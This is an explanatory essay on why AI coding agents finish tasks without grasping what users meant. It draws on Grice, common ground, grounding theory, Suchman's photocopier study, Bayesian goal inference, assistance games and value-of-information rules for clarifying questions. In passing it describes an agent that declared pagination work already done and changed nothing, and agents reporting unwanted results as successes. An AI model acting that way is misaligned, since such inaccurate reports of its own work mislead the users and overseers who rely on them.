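# Why AI agents misread what users want: shared context, machine understanding and the evidence from use

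## What a request leaves unsaid, and how people fill the gap

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop to work towards a user's goal. Agents edit code, search the web, fill in forms and send messages. A common complaint is that their work can be complete and run without errors but still differ from what the user meant.

A developer asks a coding agent to paginate a long list on a website, which means splitting it into portions that load separately. The developer has in mind numbered pages with links at the bottom, but the agent builds infinite scroll, in which more items load as the reader moves down. The list no longer loads all at once, so by most technical checks the agent has done the job. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, report this mix-up from the logs of real coding sessions and class it as a "plausible concretization"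 of a request that left something open.

### How an agent works

A program sends the model a block of text containing the user's message, a list of available tools and a record of the work so far. If the model replies with a request to use a tool, such as one that opens a file or runs a command, the program carries it out, adds the result to the block and sends everything back. The cycle ends when the model writes a closing message to the user. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) compares tools that bring in facts, such as a weather report, to sensors, and tools that change things to effectors. With the second kind, an agent that misreads a request can spend money or overwrite files before anyone notices the mistake.

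The block of text has a maximum size, called the context window, and the model can use no other information about the present task. The block doesn't include the developer's remark to a colleague at lunch, or last week's session with the same agent, unless a saved record of that session is added. If every other list on the site has numbered pages, the model can use that fact only after the agent opens the relevant files.

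Companies train the underlying model in stages. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and from this it picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal about how people phrase requests. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and further training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Companies later added training that rewards results a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. Tang and colleagues note that this removes the need for human judges. In the pagination case, however, a test that items 21 to 40 load on demand passes for both numbered pages and infinite scroll, so a reward based on that test cannot favour the version the developer wanted.

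### Instruction and intention

Tang and colleagues use "instruction" for what the developer explicitly asked for and "intention" for what the developer actually wanted, including the part that went unsaid. Infinite scroll satisfies a fair reading of the instruction but not the intention.

Finishing a task and understanding the person who set it come apart at the same point. An agent finishes when its result meets the stated terms or passes some check. To understand the request, in a modest working sense, it has to get right the choices that the terms leave open and that the user cares about. (Whether this amounts to understanding in any fuller sense is a matter for the competing accounts of machine understanding.)

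*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its words and the available context together don't determine a single sequence of actions. Context matters because "Add pagination" is a complete request in a project with one pagination component and a written rule to use it, but not in an empty project. Taken literally, the definition covers almost every request, because a programmer can build the same feature in countless ways, but users don't care about most of the differences. The term is more useful when it refers to requests that leave open a choice the user cares about, since those are the ones that cause trouble.

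People leave such choices open for several reasons. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people tend to leave out whatever seems obvious to them. A developer who has only ever pictured numbered pages does not notice that the request never says "numbered". *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a taxonomy of tools in which people and AI create things together, adds that users sometimes leave things open on purpose. Some of those tools respond with what it calls "default and edit", filling the gap with a value that stays until the user changes it, much as the agent did when it built infinite scroll.

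Sometimes people have not settled what they want when they make a request. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) gives a constructed example. A manager asks a colleague to look into the Henderson account before Friday, and the colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager replies that this was not what was needed but cannot say what was. Over two more exchanges the request becomes a call to the client, and then a short summary for a meeting. The taxonomy identifies such cases by whether the person can state the wish when asked directly. A clarifying question, one that settles what the user means before the agent acts, would get the answer "numbered pages" from the developer in seconds, but it would have got little from the manager, who apparently had to see a wrong answer first. This happens in real programming too.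 Tang and colleagues observe that developers often change direction as they see what the agent produces. Some of the mismatch between request and result would therefore remain even if the agent understood every request perfectly.

### Implicature and common ground

The standard account of how people recover unstated meaning begins with the British philosopher Paul Grice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* illustrates it with the question "Could you close the door?" A hearer usually works out that this is a request and closes the door, rather than answering "Yes". Grice used the term "conversational implicature" for meaning that a hearer can work out in this way, beyond the literal words.

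His explanation rests on the cooperative principle, the expectation that speakers contribute what the exchange requires at that stage, given its accepted purpose. The course handout *Grice's System* lists the more specific maxims under this principle in four groups. Under quantity, speakers are expected to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Under quality, they are expected not to say what they believe is false or lack evidence for. Relation covers relevance, and manner covers clarity, brevity and order. A hearer derives an implicature by assuming that the speaker is following the maxims, or at least the cooperative principle, and working out what the speaker must think for that to be true.

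Suppose a human colleague gets the developer's request, which mentions pagination without saying what kind. Under the maxim of quantity, a developer who wanted an unusual kind should have said more, so this one presumably wants the usual kind and trusts the colleague to see this. The inference is sound, but its result depends on what the colleague considers usual. On a site full of numbered lists, that means numbered pages, but someone who mostly builds social media feeds may think of infinite scroll.

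Davies (2000) argues that Grice's cooperative principle is about rationality, and that reading it as everyday cooperation is misguided. An eager and agreeable assistant can therefore still be bad at implicature. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a test of agents in a simulated workplace, gives an example from earlier models. An agent asked a simulated colleague whom on the team it should introduce itself to next. The colleague suggested Chen Xinyi, saying she would be a great person to connect with. The agent got the name but missed the implication that it should now introduce itself to her. It treated the task as finished and never contacted her.

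What counts as "usual" depends on the background the two parties share. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave the standard definition of this background, or common ground. A proposition is common ground when everyone in the conversation accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Each accepted assertion joins the common ground and rules out some possibilities that were open before. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues, 2025) summarises Stalnaker as saying that this background guides both how speakers choose their words and how they want hearers to take them.

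Nobody can check the endless series of beliefs about beliefs implied by "and so on" in the second it takes to understand a sentence. Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall proposed in 1981 that people instead rely on a few kinds of evidence that justify the whole series at once. One is a shared community, which lets two web developers each assume that the other knows what a link is. Another is shared surroundings. In-Mind's *How on Earth Do People Understand Each Other in Everyday Conversation?* explains that when two people are together and attending to roughly the same thing, they take that thing as shared. The third is earlier conversation, since people usually don't need to repeat what has already come up without objection.

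A colleague at the next desk can interpret the pagination request using the conventions of the trade, the website on both their screens, and Monday's meeting about how the lists should look. The agent's training text covers those conventions more widely than any one person's memory does, but contains little or nothing about this particular team. The agent can see only the files it opens, and it has only as much of the earlier conversation as its context window holds. Researchers disagree on whether a machine can have common ground. Bansal and colleagues use the term to mean operational alignment between user and agent, and state that they are not suggesting agents understand as people do. That definition is enough to describe what goes wrong.

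People also misjudge what knowledge they share. Sarkar and colleagues studied 200 text conversations in which users of Ubuntu, an operating system, helped one another fix problems. In one, the helper tells the asker to use the `cd` command, which changes folders, and suggests it should be easy. Several messages later the asker wants to know what to type, because the helper had assumed knowledge the asker didn't have. Annotators found such disruptions, called "friction" in the study, in 61% of the conversations. The sample deliberately favoured long conversations, so the rate for ordinary ones is probably lower. Friction appeared in 53% of the conversations that solved the problem and 64% of those that made no progress, a modest gap with about sixty conversations in each group. It seems safe to conclude that competent people typing to each other about a technical task often start with wrong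 assumptions about what the other knows. Many still reach the goal because they notice the problem and fix it.

### Grounding and its price

Noticing and mending are part of what Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call grounding. They start from a recorded exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and then she answers no. Alan had uttered the whole question at the start, but on their account he had not succeeded in asking it when Barbara first replied.

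A contribution to a conversation has two phases: presentation, in which one person says something, and acceptance, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. The pair continue until they reach what Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion, the mutual belief that the hearer has understood well enough for current purposes. People need more evidence of understanding when more is at stake. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, gives the example of two people arranging to meet at a restaurant. If one will be at the bar anyway and punctuality hardly matters, he needs less evidence that the other has understood the plan. When people need exact wording, they do more to check it. In British calls to directory enquiries, callers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time.

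According to Clark and Brennan, speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than simply waiting for signs of trouble. Three common forms of this evidence are acknowledgments such as "uh huh", unbroken attention, and a relevant next turn, such as a fitting answer to a question. The next turn matters most for agents. In conversation it comes within a second or so and takes a few words. When an agent goes straight to work, its next turn is the finished product, so the developer may not learn how the agent interpreted "pagination" until they open the page and scroll.

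The same theory explains why short, incomplete requests are sensible. Under Clark and Brennan's principle of least collaborative effort, the two parties minimise the work they do together, from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. The principle replaces an older view that speakers should make just enough effort to produce an utterance the hearer will understand fully and at once. It often takes less joint work to say something rough and let the other person ask questions than to compose a request that needs no clarification. Speakers may also not know enough about the listener to compose one. On this view, "Add pagination" is an efficient opening, provided that the listener asks about anything unclear. If the listener never checks, the speaker's initial saving in effort is lost to rework later.

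Establishing common ground takes less effort with practice. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reviews experiments in which pairs of people repeatedly described unfamiliar figures to each other. Their descriptions got shorter as they settled on names, and they needed fewer clarifications and repairs. Similarly, two colleagues who have built ten lists together can leave a lot out of the eleventh request. A user whose agent starts each session afresh has to rebuild common ground every time, and may not realise it.

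### Typing to an agent

The effort that grounding takes depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight properties a medium can have, which they call constraints, and use them to compare seven media, from face-to-face talk to letters. Their list predates AI agents but applies readily to them.

| Constraint | Meaning | Face to face | Email | Typing to an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Both share the same physical surroundings | Yes | No | No, though both can open the same files |
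| Visibility | Each can see the other | Yes | No | No |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking | Yes | No | No |
| Cotemporality | A message arrives at about the time its author produces it | Yes | No | Yes while the user is watching; in effect no once the agent works alone |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Yes | No | Hardly; the user can interrupt, but there are no nods or murmurs |
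| Sequentiality | Turns stay in order | Yes | No | Yes, within a session |
| Reviewability | The parties can go back over earlier messages | No | Yes | Yes for the user; for the agent, within the context window |
| Revisability | The author can change a message before sending it | No | Yes | Yes |

A short typed exchange with an agent therefore resembles the keyboard conferencing of the 1980s, except that people can also revise a message before sending it. As the agent works alone for longer, the exchange becomes more like email. It lacks the properties that give people evidence of understanding with almost no effort, such as a puzzled look or a badly timed pause. The properties that remain favour careful drafting and rereading. Poelitz and colleagues note that a well-made message which the recipient can reread may help grounding a lot when one side knows more than the other, but that people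 write only as much as they believe necessary. Their review also cites an experiment in which people were less willing to repair misunderstandings when they believed their partner was an AI.

Clark and Brennan also describe eleven costs of communicating that change with the medium, and a few of them bear directly on agents. Formulating and typing a request takes effort, which discourages users from writing long specifications. Where handing over a turn takes work, people try to do more within each turn. Faults do more damage the longer they stand, because a misunderstanding of one utterance tends to undermine the next. Repairs take much more effort when the two parties are not present at the same time. Together, these costs push a user towards one brief message and an agent towards one long stretch of work, with the first real check at the end.

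A shared view of the work can reduce the effort needed to reach an understanding. In a study of remote bicycle repair that Poelitz and colleagues describe, pairs did better side by side, where both could immediately see the effect of each action, than over an audio or video link. Adding video to the audio did not significantly improve performance. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that a view of the work area often helps more than a view of a face. For the developer, a preview of the list as it takes shape would probably reveal the infinite scroll sooner than conversation would.

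### The photocopier that could not see its users

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985, published as a book in 1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman examined what happens when one party to an exchange is a machine with very little access to the other. She discusses an earlier study by Julie Burke, which compared ways of teaching someone to assemble a toy water pump. Whether the instructor could interact with the learner mattered more than whether the instructions were spoken or written. Instructors who sat with the learner began with minimal descriptions and watched what happened. Those who could not interact over-explained, apparently to prevent problems they would be unable to correct.

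Suchman's machine was an "expert help system" attached to a large and fairly complex photocopier. Its designers wanted it to be as portable as written instructions and as timely as a human instructor. A user first answered questions on a screen about the originals and the desired copies. The system used the answers to select a plan and displayed the plan's steps as instructions. It moved on when its sensors registered the effect of the right action, such as a closed cover, a document in the feeder or a selection on the screen. After each change, it checked the procedure from the last step backwards until it found an unmet condition, so it could skip instructions for steps the user had already done. It had no access to the users' talk, their glances and gestures, or the content of the pages.

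Suchman videotaped people who had never used the system. She encouraged them to work in pairs, because people doing a job together tell each other what they think is going on. She set out the recordings in four columns: the users' actions that the machine could not detect, those it could, what the machine displayed, and the designer's reasons for displaying it. Almost everything that let a human observer understand the users' behaviour was in the first column.

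One pair of users wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. The procedure required making a single loose master copy first, so one sheet came out. "We're supposed to have 5 copies and we only got one," one of them said, and they stopped to look for a mistake, though there was none. Suchman calls this a false alarm, in which the users mistook an intermediate stage for a failed result. Because the machine was in a normal state, the system provided no remedy.

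The opposite case, which she calls a garden path, did more damage. Two users wanted four copies of a document of several pages. The instructions told them to load all the pages together, but they loaded only the first, as older copiers required. The sensors detected a document in the feeder, which met the condition for copying, and the machine made four copies of page one. "So it made four of the first?" a user asked, looking at the display. The display showed that the copies were ready, which was consistent with both her understanding and the designer's. She removed page one and put in page two. The machine couldn't continue until the feeder was empty, so it kept displaying the instruction to remove the original. She believed she already had, so she waited for the machine to continue.

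The users treated the exchange with the machine like a conversation. They took a new instruction as confirmation that their last action had been right, and silence as a sign that it was incomplete. They read a repeated instruction as a call either to do the step again or to correct it. When people closed the wrong lid, the system returned to an earlier step, and at first they mistook the old instruction for the next one. Suchman also recalls an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, in which students put yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to a supposed counsellor whose answers were random. The students found coherent advice in the answers, and explained contradictions by supposing that the counsellor had learned more or had some deeper purpose. People are so good at making sense of replies that a machine can seem to understand them when they have supplied all the meaning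 themselves.

Suchman concluded that breakdowns that two people could easily detect and repair face to face became "fatal" between person and machine. The study followed a few users of one system and gives no rates, so it shows how such failures arise but not how often. A present-day agent also has far better access to the user than that system had. It can read whatever the user types, and the question "So it made four of the first?" would probably have been enough for it to spot the missing pages. But it still has no access to what the user thinks, looks at or does outside the conversation and the files. Work that passes a check also still looks like confirmation to both sides, which is how infinite scroll can pass its tests and be reported as a success.

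### The argument, and its rival

The view that agents finish tasks without understanding the person who asked draws these strands together. It has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Requests are underspecified. There is little to dispute here. People omit what seems obvious to them, and least collaborative effort makes brevity reasonable.

2. People fill the gaps from common ground, and check with each other when it runs short. The research on conversation supports this, with the reservation from the Ubuntu chats that people often get it wrong first and succeed by repair.

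3. Agents lack the relevant common ground or do not build it. These are separate claims. An agent may lack the team's history because nobody recorded it, or it may have the chance to read a file or ask a question and not take it.

4. Training and tests reward finishing. Rewards for checkable results fit this description closely. Training on human preferences fits it less well, since people can prefer the answer that better matches what someone meant, although the person comparing the answers is often not the one who made the request. As for tests, *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, contrasts its users, many of whom correct the agent as they go, with benchmarks that give complete instructions at the start.

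5. So agents finish the wrong thing. The premises make this likely without guaranteeing it. An agent with no knowledge of a particular user can still be right most of the time, if its default is what most people want. The argument therefore also needs the claim that users' wishes depart from the default often enough to matter, and only evidence from use can establish that.

The rival explanation is that agents understand well enough and that people tell them too little. Voloshin (2026) makes the complaint about people in *Stop treating AI agents like mind readers*, an opinion piece by the head of a firm that sells AI-integration services. Voloshin writes that we explain context and check understanding with other people, but give AI commands such as "improve our marketing" and hope for the best. By that reasoning, the developer who wanted numbered pages should have said so. Voloshin does not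 accept that agents understand well enough, and thinks people are wrong to treat a language model as an oracle that understands their business. The overall record gives the rival explanation some support, since *SWE-chat* gives 87.5% of its sessions a success rating of 50 or more. But one of Voloshin's examples counts against it, because a user who asks for a basic four-function calculator has said enough, and still gets a login page and a leaderboard.

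A second pagination task offers more direct evidence, but it is also ambiguous. *Context-Augmented Code Generation* (2026) had a coding agent add pagination to the part of a program that returns a list of users. Working from the code alone, the agent scored 0 out of 5 for compliance with the team's recorded decisions. It scored 5 out of 5 when it also had access to those decisions and to complaints from business partners about mixed pagination styles. However, the scoring measured compliance with decisions that only the better-informed agent received. Missing context is also unlikely to explain the whole failure, because the request had already said that the program returned all users at once and had asked for a marker that leads to the next page. Even so, the agent without the records found some pagination helpers in the code, declared the work already done and changed nothing.

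It is hard to tell the two explanations apart by looking only at the outcome, because at least four failures produce the same infinite scroll. The agent lacked information if nothing in the files or the conversation pointed to numbered pages. It guessed wrongly if it had read the site's other lists, all of them numbered, and still chose infinite scroll. It failed to ask if the evidence was mixed and one short question would have settled the matter. It failed to act on what it had understood if its own plan said "numbered pages" but the code did something else. A longer request would supply the missing information and would often improve the guess or make the question unnecessary, but it would do little for an agent that planned the right thing and built another.

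## Inferring a goal and deciding when to ask: the formal theory

The four failures behind the unwanted infinite scroll occur at different steps between reading a request and acting on it. Researchers have expressed those steps as a calculation, which mostly consists of a rule for updating probabilities and a comparison of the downsides of possible actions.

### From request to goal

Bayes' rule covers the first step:

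P(goal | request) ∝ P(request | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability that the user has a certain goal, given the words of the request. The prior, P(goal), is the probability of that goal before the user typed anything. The likelihood, P(request | goal), is the probability that someone with that goal would phrase the request this way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". For each candidate goal, the agent multiplies the prior by the likelihood, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

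The pagination request can be worked through with invented numbers. Suppose half of the developers who want a long list split up want numbered pages, and half want infinite scroll. In the first group, 60% would type "add pagination". In the second, only 15% would, because most would type "infinite scroll". Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.30 and 0.075, so an agent using these figures would put the probability of numbered pages at 0.30/0.375, or 0.80. Another agent might have the same estimates of how developers phrase each request but a prior of only 0.1 for numbered pages, perhaps because it learned from a lot of code for social media feeds. That agent would put the probability at 0.31 and build infinite scroll.

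Other evidence changes the probabilities in the same way. The second agent might open the site's other lists and find page numbers. If that finding is three times as probable when the developer wants page numbers here too, the agent's probability that the developer wants them rises from 0.31 to 0.57, and it correctly builds page numbers.

### Where the likelihood comes from

The likelihood requires a theory of how people choose words. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, proposed what linguists now call the Rational Speech Acts model, which expresses some of Grice's maxims mathematically. In their example, a speaker must use a single word to pick out one of three objects (a blue square, a blue circle and a green square), and says "blue".

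The model has three layers, which Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out in roughly this form, with u for the utterance and m for the meaning:

- Literal listener: L₀(m | u) ∝ P(m) if u is true of m, and 0 otherwise
- Speaker: S(u | m) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(m | u) − cost(u)])
- Pragmatic listener: L₁(m | u) ∝ S(u | m) × P(m)

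The literal listener rules out only the objects the word doesn't describe, so "blue" leaves the blue square and the blue circle with a probability of 0.5 each. The speaker weighs how likely a word is to lead this listener to the right object against the effort of saying it. When the parameter α is 0, the speaker chooses words at random, and as α grows, the speaker gets closer to always choosing the best word. The pragmatic listener uses Bayes' rule to infer the object, with the probability that the speaker would choose the word for each object as the likelihood.

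With α at 1 and no difference in effort, a speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" two times in three, because that word fits nothing else, and "blue" otherwise. No single word picks out the blue square, so a speaker who means it says "blue" half the time. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" therefore gives the square a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.33), or 0.6, and the circle 0.4. A strong enough prior can reverse this, so "blue" may still mean the circle if everyone has just been talking about the circle.

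The pagination request works similarly. If "pagination" and "infinite scroll" are the only phrases available, the basic model gives numbered pages a probability of 0.75, because the developer didn't say "infinite scroll". But if the developer could have said "numbered pages" just as easily, the probability drops back to 0.5, because they didn't say that either. The result therefore depends a good deal on which alternative phrasings the modeller lists.

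Frank and Goodman tested the model by asking people online to place bets. Bets by 206 people on which word a speaker would choose correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98, and bets by 263 people on which object a word referred to correlated at 0.99. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, found that the second correlation is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. In only about 17% of the original trials would reasoning about the speaker single out an object. In the others, either the word alone was enough or no reasoning could fully determine which object was meant. Across three new experiments, a model of a literal listener with a measured prior fitted people's answers as well as the full model did.

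This is a real problem for the model as an account of how people listen, at least in one-off online games. It matters less for an agent, which mainly needs the part of the model that describes how speakers choose their words. Sikos and colleagues agree that the speakers in these games chose informative words.

### Assistance games

Inference alone gives an agent no reason to care about the goal it has inferred. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied the reason by treating help as a game for two players, a human and a robot. Later authors call it an assistance game. It consists of:

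- a set of states the world can be in, and a set of actions for each player
- a rule that gives the probability of the next state, given the current state and both actions
- a reward that depends on the state, both actions and a parameter θ (theta), which stands for what the human wants
- a starting distribution over states and values of θ, and a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

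Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows θ. The robot starts with only the prior. In the pagination case, the robot is the coding agent, θ is the kind of list the developer has in mind, and the state includes the code.

Because they share the reward, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by teaching it, although the rules of the game require neither. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The human first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. A human with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples and, acting alone, would make two of them, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, they give up 0.02, but the robot responds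 with 50 of each, worth 50. So the human does better by choosing items that guide the robot, even if they would choose differently alone. A robot that assumes the human is acting as they would alone will misread such lessons.

Watching the human is useful because their actions carry information about θ. Asking a question can also provide that information. A question doesn't change the code, and it slightly reduces the shared reward by taking the human's time, but it is worthwhile if the answer leads to a better build. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that ordinary training on human preferences lacks this incentive. Such training rewards single replies that people rate highly, which discourages a model from asking or hedging.

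### When a question is worth its cost

Decision theorists worked out in the 1960s how much a piece of information is worth to someone about to act. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies their result to agents. The value of a question is the expected value of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of the best action now. An agent should ask when that difference exceeds the burden of asking.

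Suppose a wrong build wastes 30 minutes of the developer's time, while a question takes 2 minutes and the answer tells the agent exactly what to build. If p is the agent's confidence in its best guess, building at once wastes (1 − p) × 30 minutes on average. The agent should therefore ask whenever p is below 1 − 2/30, or about 0.93. At 0.80, building at once wastes 6 minutes on average, so asking saves 4.

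Two kinds of error can keep an agent from asking. The first is overconfidence. If the agent puts its confidence at 0.97 but is right only 80% of the time on requests like this, it builds at once, expecting an average loss of 0.9 minutes when the developer actually loses 6. The second is overestimating the time lost to a question. If training has left the agent behaving as though a question took 10 minutes, the confidence it needs to build without asking falls to 0.67, so it doesn't ask even if its confidence is an accurate 0.80.

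Real requests usually leave several choices open. If an agent guesses on ten independent choices and each guess has a 95% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time. Yet an agent that considers the choices one by one asks nothing, because 0.95 is above the threshold. This is correct for each choice alone, since a guess loses 1.5 minutes on average and a question takes 2. But if each error loses a separate 30 minutes, the expected loss for the whole job is 15 minutes, so a single message that settled all ten choices would be worthwhile if it took less time than that.

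The threshold also rises with the stakes. If a wrong step, such as overwriting a database, would waste ten hours, a 2-minute question is worthwhile until confidence reaches 0.997. A fixed rule such as "ask below 90%" will therefore be wrong for many tasks, and *Value of Information* and *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) both criticise such rules for this reason. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses the same reasoning to model when people ask clarifying questions, and predicts that uncertainty matters most where mistakes do the most harm.

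An agent needs less confidence to act without asking when mistakes are quick to correct. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, point out that acting can itself be a way of asking, if the user sees the result and can object. If the developer can look at a preview and have it changed in a total of 3 minutes, the threshold is 0.33. With only two candidates, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the agent should build without asking.

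The time lost to a question also doesn't stay at 2 minutes. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers one person who supervises several tasks at once. The agent may then do better to search for the answer itself, leaving the person free for other tasks, or to ask and work on something else while it waits.

### The four failures in these terms

| Failure | What goes wrong in the calculation | What an observer would have to check |
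|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Nothing within the agent's reach favours the right goal | Whether the files or the conversation held a clue |
| Wrong guess | The evidence was there, but a poor prior or likelihood put the wrong goal on top | What the agent had read before it chose |
| Failure to ask | A question was worth more than it cost, and the agent acted anyway | How often the agent is right at that level of confidence, and what a question would have cost |
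| Failure to act on what was understood | The right goal came out on top, and the agent did something else | Whether the result matches the agent's own plan |

The first three can occur together. An agent with no information about the list may also be overconfident and so fail to ask. Missing information need not be anyone's fault, and an agent is right not to ask a question that would cause more trouble than it prevents, even when its guess turns out badly.

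The last failure lies outside the inference model. All the formulas above assume that the agent chooses the best action given its probabilities. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for training agents to choose their questions, partly drops this assumption. It scores a question by what the agent actually does with the answer, because an agent may ignore or misuse it. A developer who replies "numbered pages" and still gets infinite scroll has lost 2 minutes to the question as well as 30 to the wrong result.

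### What built systems have achieved

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, an assistant that infers goals from words and actions together. CLIPS assumes the human makes a plan for both parties and then mentions part of it. For each possible goal, it computes such a plan, and a language model estimates how probable the instruction would be given that plan. CLIPS then picks the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain possible.

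One test of CLIPS was a grid puzzle in which a player needs keys to reach one of four gems. In a typical problem, the player walks some way and says "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. Over 30 problems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 using words and actions together, compared with 0.55 from the words alone and 0.31 from the actions alone. Of the keys and doors it chose to help with, 97% were right, compared with 58% to 65% for assistants that took the instruction literally and 83% for the 100 people who judged the same kind of problem. In a second test, set in a simulated household, a person lays three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to work out that this means three of each. CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63 in this test, compared with 0.37 from the words alone.

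CLIPS also handled some cases where the goal stayed uncertain. When asked to unlock a red door when there were two, it chose the one that led to both likely gems. OpenAI's GPT-4V did worst on the grid puzzle, at 0.29, but it is a 2023 model, so its score is weak evidence about current models. The advantage of combining words with actions is the more lasting result. The test worlds were very small, though, with four gems or 6 to 12 household tasks, and CLIPS could not ask questions.

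Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a program that can also ask questions. It has a language model list the user's possible intentions, weighs them, predicts how the user might answer, and asks only if it calculates that asking is better than acting. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model that other researchers had specially trained to ask satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The program also beat an agent that always asked, by around 6 points, so more answers do not necessarily make a better plan. The similar method of Dong and colleagues matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 comparisons, across guessing games, diagnosis, flights and shopping. Language models or fixed datasets stood in for the users in these tests, and simulated users may answer more readily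 than busy people do.

Laidlaw and colleagues studied a much larger set of goals, this time without language. In their version of the building game Minecraft, a player builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten block types, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. The pair gains a point for each correct block and loses one for each wrong block.

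A standard reinforcement learning method failed here because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search through possible moves, the kind used to master chess and Go, then uses those predictions to choose an action.

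With a simulated human, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3% and saved the human almost no actions. Sixteen people then each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with each assistant, and with an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to correction. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

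The study shows that an assistant can be useful while it is still uncertain about the goal, and that it can learn what someone wants by watching them work, although the sample of sixteen people was small and the structure of a Minecraft house makes the next block fairly predictable. A coding agent that works alone for an hour can't learn from watching the user during that time.

### Objections

Critics can fairly say that people are not the rational speakers and actors these models describe, and the results support them. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight different models of the human, and the models that acted purely to maximise reward predicted real players badly and produced the worst assistants. The usual reply is to model people as only roughly rational, which is the role of α in the speech model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their robot learned best when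 it expected the human to be somewhat noisy. If it expects random behaviour it learns nothing, and if it expects perfection it cannot tell similar goals apart. Laidlaw and colleagues got their best assistants from a human model that combined planning with imitation of recorded players. This reply seems good enough to me where someone has recordings of real people doing the task, though how people depart from rationality then becomes a question for data rather than theory.

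Leaving the right goal off the list is a more serious problem. Under Bayes' rule, a goal with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Worse, an agent whose list of goals omits numbered pages assigns no value to asking about them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a language model to propose goals in ordinary words and revise them during the conversation, which is much better than a fixed list. But their question-answering program keeps only about five goals at a time, and the model that proposes them may have the same blind spot that caused the bad default. An open question such as "What should the list look like?" can bring in a goal the agent had not included, but Dong and colleagues use closed questions to keep the calculation manageable, and these mostly can't add new goals.

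The assistance game also assumes that the human knows θ. The manager who asked about the Henderson account did not, and none of the replies above deals with such cases.

The last objection is that exact calculation is impossible for realistic tasks because there are too many combinations of goals, actions and beliefs. This objection has stronger replies than the earlier ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that their game is exponentially easier to solve than cooperative games in general, because θ is the only private information. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by another exponential factor and removes the requirement that the human be rational. AssistanceZero and the question-asking programs use approximations. Most of the question-asking programs look only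 one question ahead, so they can miss pairs of questions that are useful only together.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether a capable language model approximates all this without being told to. They used GPT-5.4-mini, a small model whose reasoning effort the experimenter can set. Above the low setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. It apparently used the extra reasoning mostly to compose an answer and did little to check whether the user had said enough.

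## Competing accounts of machine understanding

In the formal theory, an agent understands a request if it gives the right goal a high enough probability and acts on that goal. Many philosophers and computer scientists think understanding takes more, but they disagree about what is missing. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense", and 49% disagreed (cited in Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023, *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*).

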